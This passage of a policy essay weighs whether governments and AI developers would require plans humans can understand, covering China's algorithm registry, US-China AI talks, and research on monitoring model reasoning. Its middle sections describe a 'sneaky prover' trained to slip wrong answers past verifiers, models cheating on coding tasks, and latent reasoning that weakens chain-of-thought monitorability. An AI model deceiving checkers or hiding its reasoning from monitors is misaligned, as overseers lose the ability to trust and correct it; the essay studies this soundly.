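Bradford's five conditions do not include protection against retaliation by another government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The EU has a large market but depends on American chips and AI models. A legibility rule that mainly burdened American developers could provoke a dispute in which the EU had more to lose than the developers.

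It is hard to say how much such pressure has already changed European law. The Commission said it proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies had also lobbied for a delay. Still, the threats count against Bradford's 2012 claim that other states can do little to constrain the EU. A government that protects its own developers can penalize Europe for a rule even if those developers would have complied with it.

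Companies might also comply only on paper. A New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. When researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers, they found published audits for only 18. The law gives employers wide discretion over whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many had broken it.

A legibility rule could fail in a similar way. Even if the grid vendor supplied the full plan rather than a summary, the operator could keep a signed approval for every plan while its engineers had only a few minutes to read each one. If companies elsewhere copied this procedure, they would produce the same paperwork without making any plan easier to understand.

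### Evidence that the rule was spreading

The clearest evidence would be a developer that stopped selling opaque planning systems outside Europe soon after the EU adopted a legibility rule, even though no other law required the change and it cost the developer money. Comparing that developer with companies that sell nothing in Europe would help rule out other explanations. If those companies made the same change at the same time, the cause might be a recent accident or a fall in the cost of legible plans.

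To test whether a European rule had made AI plans easier to understand elsewhere, researchers could ask engineers in, say, Texas and Germany to predict the main effects of plans from the same vendor. A new approval button in the Texas product would not be enough evidence. If both groups did equally well, and better than before the rule, the vendor had probably made its plans easier to understand in both places. If only the German engineers improved, the vendor had limited that change to Europe.

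The same test could not detect opaque AI that a developer used only in its own laboratory. To detect that, outside evaluators would need to see which models the developer used for research and who had understood each model's plans before it acted.

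## The case that governments want understandable AI for their own control

A government might limit AI to plans humans can understand even if its rivals don't, because it wants to stay in charge of its own firms, officials and armed forces. Suppose one private company's AI plans the switching for the whole national grid, and neither the company's engineers nor the energy ministry's can follow the plans. Ministers would then have to answer for a power supply that nobody in the country really directs. They might have similar fears about officials who let AI decide who gets a permit, or about officers who pass on orders that an AI drafted.

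China has already acted on part of this interest. Since 2022 it has required many companies to tell the state how their algorithms work.

### China's algorithm registry

On 31 December 2021, China issued rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts, videos or products a user sees and in what order. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 1, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, lists socialist values, national security and the lawful rights of citizens among the aims. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies control of information as a central goal of these rules and of China's later rules on synthetic content and generative AI.

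Providers must file with the registry if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most large social networks can. They have ten working days after launching a service to file through a website that, according to China Justice Observer, opened the day the rules took effect. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), according to Digital Policy Alert's translation of the penalty clause. The authorities can also suspend updates to its service, which would hurt a large platform much more than the fine.

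The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that led the work on the rules, released the first 30 filings in August 2022. They covered algorithms from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that the public filings were usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as the algorithm's fundamentals and its operating mechanism.

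Sheehan and Du also studied the registry's user manual, whose screenshots show that companies tell the regulator more than the public sees. A company must name and give the source of every data set it used to train the model, and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. It must also upload its own assessment of the algorithm's security. Other pages have titles about the algorithm's strategy and risks, but the manual does not show what companies must write there. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry apparently does not give officials direct access to companies' code, contrary to what some observers had thought.

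### The filing for Weibo's "hot search"

The Chinese social network Weibo has a "hot search" list that ranks the topics attracting attention. Weibo's public filing says it adds together a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

Suppose a pop concert scores 50 for searches, 30 for discussion and 20 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 1.2, so its final score is 120. A factory strike scores 60, 40 and 30, but has a coefficient of 0.8, so its final score is 104. The concert ranks higher even though the strike scores higher on all three of Weibo's measures of popularity.

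An official reading the filing would learn which company runs the list, what kinds of activity it counts, and that one multiplier can outweigh all of them. The official would then know to ask Weibo how it sets the multiplier, but wouldn't find the answer in the filing. Sheehan and Du note that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could practically have guessed the description. The private part of the filing should help more, since a list of training data might reveal that the company had left out certain kinds of users or topics.

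Neither part would explain a particular action. If the strike disappeared from the list, an official who had only the filing could not tell whether users had lost interest, Weibo had changed the multiplier, or an employee had removed the topic.

A filing for the grid planner would have the same limitation. The vendor could truthfully write that its system chooses switching operations to minimise the expected loss of supply. That description would fit both the plan with forty clear steps and the file of 20,000 settings. The engineers need to know why today's plan should work, but the vendor would have written the description months earlier.

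The grid planner probably wouldn't have to file, because it does not influence public opinion. The Chinese government designed the registry around its fears at the time, mainly the spread of information it could not control. The rules also address monopolies and the dangerous working conditions that dispatching algorithms create for delivery drivers.

Officials may not understand what they receive, either. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator in a meeting. But they compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which many people called futile until the government gradually tightened them. With a basic description of every influential algorithm, officials at least know what to ask for next.

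### Filing for synthetic content and generative AI

China has since extended the filing duty to other kinds of AI. Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video) took effect in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI followed that August. *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a page by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, traces the filing requirements in both, and in the later measures on labelling AI content, back to the 2022 rules. The duty still applies only to services that can affect public opinion or mobilise people.

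The generative AI measures give officials wider powers. During an inspection, officials can require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. The provider must also pass a security assessment, much of which concerns the model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass this test without anyone understanding how it chose its answers.

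ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two scholars who disagree about how much power the registry now gives the state. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies now only have to register their security assessments with a local office and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice begun to treat registration more like licensing. If he is right, officials can stop a generative AI service from reaching the public, a much stronger power than receiving a form ten days after launch. Under a legibility rule, officials or engineers would need a similar power over individual plans.

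The measures do not apply to generative AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could use an opaque model for its own research, as it might be able to under European law. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but it does not require anyone to understand an AI system's plans before the system acts on them.

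The registry is good evidence that a government will demand information about AI without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is weaker evidence that governments will demand plans humans can understand, because the Chinese state has other ways to get the control it wants. It can test a model's answers, punish the company for bad ones, or shut the service down.

### Traceable AI in the American armed forces

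The United States has a similar interest in controlling its own military AI. In February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI should be traceable, which means the relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, and be able to audit its methods and data sources. Another requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

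A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is more specific. It requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface and that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Commanders have a practical reason to want AI they can understand, even without a treaty with China. They answer for what their forces do, and a weapon that behaves unpredictably may hit their own side.

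A traceable system can still produce plans that nobody understands. Suppose an AI plans how to supply a brigade. The logistics officer knows what data the developers used, how the system performed in tests and how to turn it off, but she may not know why today's plan sends forty fuel trucks over a particular bridge. The principle requires her to understand the system well enough to use it responsibly, and it lets the department decide how much understanding is "appropriate". Under a legibility rule, she would have to understand the plan before the trucks left.

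Some military decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to approve each one. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, so officers could approve only the conditions for firing.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, an interest each country also has separately.

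Press accounts differ about how much the United States and China agreed to. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* describes an agreement covering only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. A news report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. The White House's summary of the meeting supports the narrower version, under which AI could still analyse radar signals or route messages. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

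A president can keep control of the decision without understanding the AI's advice. Suppose a warning system estimates a 95% chance that missiles are incoming and recommends a launch within six minutes. If the president makes the final choice, the two countries have kept to their statement, even if no officer can explain where the 95% came from. A legibility rule would require officers to be able to explain why the system recommended a launch and what would probably follow.

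The statement shows that rivals can agree on a limit each would want anyway, since neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. It also didn't require either country to give up a weapon it wanted or let the other inspect anything.

### Legible at home and opaque abroad

A government that wants to understand its own AI may also want to prevent other governments from understanding it. If a country's officers can read a plan, so can a foreign spy who steals it. The grid operator's list of forty switching operations, with the purpose of each, would show an attacker which lines the country most needs. The attacker would need longer to interpret the 20,000 unexplained settings. So the government would want its engineers to have the clear version and would keep it secret.

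China's registry already gives the regulator information about data sets and security that the public cannot see. Sheehan and Du contrast this with model cards, which many Western developers publish so that outsiders can compare how well a model works for different groups. The Chinese authorities do not invite citizens to judge bias in that way, and the government decides what counts as a security risk.

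Some leaders may not want their own officials to understand all of an AI's plans, because an official who understands a plan can object to it, delay it or leak it. A ruler who distrusted his generals might prefer an AI that carried out his orders without explaining them to anyone, provided he trusted the AI more than the generals. Fear of losing control could then lead him to choose opaque AI. This is less likely where courts and legislatures can demand explanations, though military secrecy weakens those checks.

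### Why home rules need not become an agreement

The two-developer game helps explain why a government's interest in control may not lead to a treaty. If the players are states, D = 2, and each state gains more than 3 from being able to understand its own AI, both keep the legibility rule without needing an agreement.

Now suppose only one state gains that much. Its rival knows that the first state will keep the rule in any case, so it chooses opaque AI, which gives it 6, over restraint, which gives it 5. The first state cannot credibly threaten to abandon the rule in response, because that would hurt itself. A government that badly wants legible AI at home may therefore have less bargaining power than one that doesn't care. If D were 4, the rival would get only 4 from opaque AI and would follow the first state's example without a treaty.

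Secrecy is another obstacle. When D is 2, states with no special interest in control each gain only 2 more from a pact that both keep than from no pact. If proving compliance to foreign inspectors exposed secrets worth more than that to a state, it would do better to refuse the pact. Under Plan A, both countries would have to accept a great deal of such exposure.

Their domestic rules might also differ too much to form the basis of a treaty. A filing that reassures Chinese officials about public opinion would not show American officers whether an AI-controlled drone might attack the wrong target.

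Domestic rules can still make cooperation easier. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that before the US and Chinese governments can warn each other about serious AI incidents, each must require its own companies to report them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Each government would want the domestic reports anyway, so the only extra step is passing some of them on.

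### The US-China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks and safety of AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the Cyberspace Administration, which runs the algorithm registry, in the Chinese delegation. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In the same article, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap".

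Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* puts part of the blame on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. But the White House's list of participants includes China's science and industry ministries, so the mismatch may have had more to do with the people sent than with the institutions they represented.

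Chinese experts called for more talks before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference that February. At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They announced its form in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The governments' announcements differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

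| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain "under human control" |

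The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the different names don't necessarily mean the two governments are discussing different subjects. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the American phrase. The governments differ more on where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

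The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has given the fullest public description of the agenda. After the September summit, he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said the US and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

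Neither legibility nor monitorability appears in the two governments' announcements or in Bessent's reported remarks. If either topic enters the talks, it will most likely be through testing. Experts who compare tests could discuss whether to read a model's chain of thought, or whether an operator can predict what a plan will do. But they could instead discuss only how often a model helps someone make a weapon, which they can measure without understanding the model's reasoning.

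On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations, a much narrower category. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions no agreement about military decisions. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

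Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow for now. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on any restraint. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the military understanding in writing, their officials will have to decide whether a human who approves an AI's plan he cannot understand is "involved".

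## How much performance the rule would cost

The five views of how rivals would respond differ first on how much a legibility rule would cost each rival. In the two-developer game, keeping the rule cost a developer 3 in earnings whatever its rival did. If legible plans were instead almost as good as opaque ones, so that a lone user of opaque AI earned 6 and its rival 4, keeping the rule would cost only 1. With D = 2, each developer would then keep it if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If breaking the rule also led to lawsuits or lost sales worth more than 1, the developers wouldn't need a pact. But if a lone user of opaque AI earned 10 and its rival nothing, keeping the rule would cost 5, and each developer would break it even at D = 4 unless inspections and penalties stopped it.

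Nearly all the evidence about the size of this cost concerns readable reasoning, so it says little directly about plans.

### Where the losses would come from

A legibility rule could put the grid vendor at a disadvantage in four ways. Training its planner to write clear plans could make the planner worse at finding effective ones. The planner could also need more computing power to search for a plan that is both effective and clear. It would act later because engineers need time to read its plans. And the vendor would have to discard some excellent plans because no engineer could understand them, however long they studied them.

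A company can usually pay for more computing power, and the price tends to fall. Delay hardly matters when engineers have a week to reorganise the grid before winter, but in a storm a plan that arrives an hour late may be useless. The hardest loss to recover comes from discarding better plans because people can't understand them. Suppose the best plan would cut expected blackout losses by €10 million and the best plan the engineers understand would cut them by €9.4 million. The vendor could spend €50,000 on computing to look for a clearer plan that works as well as the best one. If no such plan exists, the rule costs the operator an expected €600,000, however much the vendor spends.

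That last loss may grow as planners improve, because a planner will rarely surprise the engineers when it is no better than they are, but might do so every day once it is much better.

### Early measurements

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Jan Hendrik Kirchner published an experiment on whether people could check a model's solutions to school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. People checking them under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

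The researchers then trained models against each other. A small "verifier" learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A "helpful prover" was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After several rounds, people had become better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, so it had lost some capability in becoming clearer. People had also become worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which supports the earlier worry that a planner might learn to write persuasive plans instead of sound ones.

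The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a smaller trade-off in January 2025. An early version of its R1 model mixed languages in its chain of thought, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. However, a chain of thought written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow, so the reward achieved only a small part of what a legibility rule would require.

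### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's December 2025 study is the most systematic attempt to measure what developers give up for reasoning that overseers can monitor. Its researchers trained a family of models, using about a hundred times as much computing power for the largest model's initial training as for the smallest's. They then trained all the models further on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and let each one think for different lengths of time, so that they could compare how easy equally capable models were to monitor.

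They measured capability by the average share of problems a model solved in three sets of hard science, maths and programming questions. They measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, they changed something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had followed. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something about the output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

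The monitorability score multiplies the share of true cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% of cheating and cleared 90% of honest work would score 0.72. One that flagged everything would score zero, because it would clear none of the honest work.

OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model using longer reasoning could match a larger one using shorter reasoning and was easier to monitor, but needed more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". It also uses the phrase for the capability a developer gives up by spending the extra computing on the smaller model instead of on longer reasoning by the larger one.

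Suppose a large model solves 70% of problems for €1 of computing each, and a small model needs €4 per problem to do as well. The tax in computing is €3 per problem. If the large model would solve 73% with €4 of computing per problem, the tax in capability is three percentage points. A developer with spare chips will care more about the lost capability, while one with a million requests a day will care more about the extra computing. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small, and says developers may have to accept it when they use stronger models for work with higher stakes.

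This result has several weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one differed noticeably from the others, perhaps by chance. They tested capability on the same kinds of problem they had used in training. They also did not account for the time a model takes to finish, which could be the deciding factor for a grid operator in a storm. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, similarly says that longer reasoning could raise costs and waiting times for companies that handle millions of requests.

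There may be more efficient ways to get some of the same benefit. When the researchers asked a model follow-up questions about an answer it had already given, its new chain of thought often gave the monitor more useful information. A developer could ask follow-up questions only about suspicious answers and use no extra computation on the others.

Developers may get some readability without giving up performance. In two of OpenAI's largest training runs at the time, more training by reward did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability can be a by-product of training models on problems with checkable answers, most consistently when the training data are varied and include practice in following instructions. But it also finds that a model can become more capable and less monitorable at the same time, so developers can't count on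 this by-product.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer that might turn down a change because it would improve a model only slightly but make its reasoning much harder to read. Even then, the Forum says other considerations may outweigh readability. The example doesn't address the harder case, where the change would improve the model a great deal.

### A tenfold guess

That harder case would arise if latent reasoning proved much more efficient than writing. Delaney and colleagues asked a miscellaneous group of people working on the technical side of AI safety how much efficiency it would add by the time of AGI. The median answer was tenfold, but the answers varied enormously. The poll was informal and concerned a technology that did not yet exist, and the respondents may take its dangers more seriously than other engineers do. Delaney says that nobody can know the figure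 until opaque models outperform the best models that reason in text. He guesses that developers would fail to coordinate if the penalty for readable reasoning exceeded about threefold.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, writes that in studies, looped transformers, another name for models with recurrent depth, have matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. That is a twofold to tenfold gain, and the top of the range happens to match the number above. But he doesn't name the studies, and a result from a small research model may not hold for a leading one. Looping part of a network is also a more limited change than the one the people in the poll had in mind, which was giving up the chain of thought altogether.

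These multipliers are easier to judge when converted into time. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models keeps growing about fivefold a year, close to its recent pace. A developer that gave up a tenfold gain would need about 17 months of this growth to make up the difference (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years).

| Efficiency given up | Source of the figure | Months of growth in computing |
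|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Lower end of the range in Kahn | 5 |
| 3 times | Delaney's guess at the limit for coordination | 8 |
| 10 times | Median in the informal poll | 17 |

This equivalence is rough. The poll was about efficiency in general, which might mean efficiency in training, in use or both, while the growth rate is for training alone. If computing grew only threefold a year, the 8 and 17 months would become 12 and 25. If it grew fivefold and better algorithms also made it three times as effective each year, they would fall to about 5 and 10.

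The figures look worrying beside Epoch AI's estimate that the best downloadable models trail the leaders by four to six months. At fivefold yearly growth, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.7 and a six-month lead to a factor of 2.2. A pact among the leaders to keep reasoning readable could therefore become hard to sustain before the penalty reached Delaney's threefold, if followers outside the pact used latent reasoning well. They might not do so quickly, because the technique could be hard to copy. The penalty would matter much less between two signatories, since both would bear it.

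Another commercial drawback of readable reasoning is that a rival that obtains a model's chains of thought can train its own model on them, a kind of copying called distillation. Kahn notes that unwritten reasoning makes distillation harder, and that American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing it. But a developer can also protect itself by keeping the chain of thought readable for its own monitors and hiding it from customers.

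### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra may be the first leading model whose developer made its reasoning less readable to gain efficiency, but the public evidence is a mix of press reports and OpenAI's own statements.

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from the press, beginning with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which also reported that the technique had improved the model's performance. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that a looped model might reason nearly as well as one with twice as many layers while needing less memory. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the reports as unsettled after Astra's release, calling them "architecture rumors".

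OpenAI's statements are narrower. Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said chain-of-thought monitoring might become harder for reasons other than such changes in architecture.

According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, however, Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The newsletter also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if Fable 5.1 succeeded on 20% of tasks, its odds would be one to four, and Astra would have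 succeeded on about 68%.

None of these figures shows how much OpenAI gained from recurrent depth. Astra is better than earlier models for many reasons, and nobody outside the company can compare it with a version trained without the technique. If the press reports and Pachocki's figure are both right, a leading developer was willing to accept somewhat less readable reasoning for an advantage of unknown size. That doesn't show that the advantage is tenfold, or that OpenAI would have refused to give it up if its rivals had done the same.

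OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026, which Pachocki co-wrote, examined why reasoning becomes harder to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, it covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Some changes in architecture helped models solve problems without writing anything down, but so did ordinary progress in predicting text. Training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. Inc. Russia adds that this control does not prove an intention to deceive, and that in some tests models with more control were no better at avoiding detection.

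These results suggest that developers may have to give up more over time to keep reasoning readable, even if none of them adopts latent reasoning. A developer that rejects a looped design loses only the efficiency it would have brought. If better prediction also makes reasoning less readable, keeping it readable might mean holding back the main source of progress in language models, or paying for extra training to offset the effect. A limit on opaque serial depth alone would not prevent this. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported a general weakening of monitorability, which also suggests that developers will have to give up more.

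### Why the cost for plans could be very different

A legibility rule would still let the grid planner use latent reasoning. If latent reasoning were ten times as efficient, the vendor could use most of that gain to search for plans and a little to explain the best one. The rule would therefore reduce performance only slightly, far less than requiring the reasoning itself to be readable.

A legibility rule could also lower performance even if making the planner's reasoning readable did not. If that reasoning ended in the file of 20,000 settings, the rule would still forbid the planner's best plan because people could not understand the file.

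OpenAI's monitorability tax doesn't include this loss because the researchers accepted any correct answer, however hard it was to understand. Correct answers to maths questions are also usually short, whereas a correct grid plan can be far too long to follow. Kirchner's experiment comes closer to measuring the loss because people had to check the solutions themselves, but it used school maths, where a clear solution nearly always exists. The checkers also weren't controlling anything, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have lost by waiting.

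In Rudin's comparison of credit-scoring models, discussed above, the understandable ones lost almost no accuracy, but they had to produce only a single score. Requiring that humans be able to understand a plan with thousands of interdependent steps might reduce performance just as little, or enough to prevent any agreement.

### An experiment that would measure it

Researchers could measure the cost by giving the same planner the same tasks with and without a requirement that people understand its plans. Suppose they take 300 past problems from a grid operator's records and rebuild them in a simulator, which then runs each problem under three conditions:

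- The planner's best plan runs as soon as it passes automatic safety checks.
- The same plan runs after a delay as long as an engineer's review would take, whether or not anyone understands it.
- The plan runs only if engineers show that they understand it. If they don't, the planner can explain it better or offer another one until a deadline, after which the operator falls back on its usual procedure.

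The engineers should have to show that they understand the plan. Before the simulator ran, they could predict the load on five important lines after the twentieth step, name the district that would lose power if a certain relay failed, and explain why the plan needed a particular switch. Researchers would set the pass mark in advance and slip in some plans with a hidden flaw, such as settings that protected one data centre but harmed everyone else. If the engineers approved most of those, the requirement would be causing delay without adding much understanding.

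*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, suggests another check. It scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same result). The vendor's two-page summary would score well for legibility and badly for coverage. Engineers given only the summary should fail the grid experiment's prediction test, and if they passed, the test would be too easy.

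With invented results, the comparison might look like this.

| Condition | Average saving per problem |
|---|---|
| Plan runs at once | €100,000 |
| Plan runs after a delay | €97,000 |
| Engineers must understand the plan | €85,000 |
| Engineers must understand it, with three times the computing power | €92,000 |

Delay would account for €3,000 of the loss. The requirement to understand the plan would cost another €12,000, of which extra computing could recover €7,000. If using ten times the computing power recovered no more than using three times as much, the remaining €5,000 would be a fair estimate of what the operator lost by giving up plans its engineers could not follow.

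To measure the loss of capability, the researchers would repeat the first condition with a second version of the planner, trained to write clear plans. Suppose this version saved €98,000 when its plans ran at once and €93,000 when the engineers had to understand them. Training for clarity would then have reduced the saving without the rule by €2,000 but raised the saving under the rule by €8,000. A vendor that opposed the rule could make it look expensive by testing only the first version, so somebody independent should choose which planners to test.

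One such experiment would not settle the question for AI in general. Engineers have good simulators for power grids, but they might do much worse at testing a plan for a military campaign or a new drug. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of planner. If the rule reduced the savings by 15% with one model and 30% with its successor, two vendors that found a pact acceptable when they signed it might both want to leave a year later.

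## Whether the rule should cover design, test results or disclosure

Two developers may both accept the drawbacks of a legibility rule but disagree about what it forbids. For example, they may disagree about whether engineers have understood a plan or merely approved it. Each could follow its own interpretation of the rule and accuse the other of cheating. A pact therefore also depends on whether anyone can word the rule so that rivals apply it in the same way.

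The wordings that researchers have proposed so far concern readable reasoning. They limit a model's design, set a test it must pass, or make its developer publish evidence about it. In one sentence each, they might read:

- Design rule: no signatory may train or use a general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth is more than twice that of an agreed reference model.
- Test rule: no signatory may use a model unless overseers catch at least 95% of its misbehaviour in an agreed test.
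- Disclosure rule: every signatory must publish the opaque serial depth and test results of each leading model within 30 days of first using it.

Suppose the grid vendor builds a planner that runs its whole network three times before writing each word, which gives it three times the opaque serial depth of the reference model. In the agreed test, overseers catch 96% of its misbehaviour. The design rule forbids this planner, but the test rule allows it, and so does the disclosure rule if the vendor publishes the planner's depth and the catch rate. None of the three rules would stop a planner it permits from sending the grid 20,000 settings that no engineer understood.

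### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much a model can work out without writing anything, but engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a more exact measure. It treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counts operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path between points that people can read, such as two successive words in a chain of thought.

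Different circuits can compute the same thing, so the definition uses the circuit whose longest path is shortest. It excludes impossibly large circuits, because a giant table listing the right answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

The simplest worked example is a network with one input, two inner layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies each of its four inputs, adds the results in pairs over two rounds, and applies the function again, which takes four steps. The output takes three more, one to multiply and two to add, so the depth is nine.

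Suppose this network runs ten times, starting each pass from the result of the last. If it writes each result in a form people can read, and the next pass uses only what it wrote, its opaque serial depth is still nine. If it loops each result back internally and writes only at the end, the depth is 90. Both versions do 90 steps of work, but a reader can check the first version's progress after every nine steps.

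The opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer grows roughly in proportion to L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values in each internal state. Longer texts therefore add little depth. But a model that replaced its written reasoning with 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning would have about 1,000 times the depth.

### A limit on design

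The main attraction of a design rule is that a developer can apply it before spending money on training. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, defines a version of opaque serial depth that can be worked out from only the model's design, its training recipe and how the developer intends to use it. The vendor would know that its looping planner broke the rule before training it.

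The rule would also place little burden on developers that kept to ordinary designs. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers will double only every three to four years if computing power keeps growing at its recent pace.

Rivals could still calculate different depths for the same model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Google's small Gemma 3 1B model at no more than 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more complicated operations to count as one step, get 1,954. A developer could hide almost all of a threefold increase in depth by using the method that gives the lowest figure for its own model and the one that gives the highest for the reference model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

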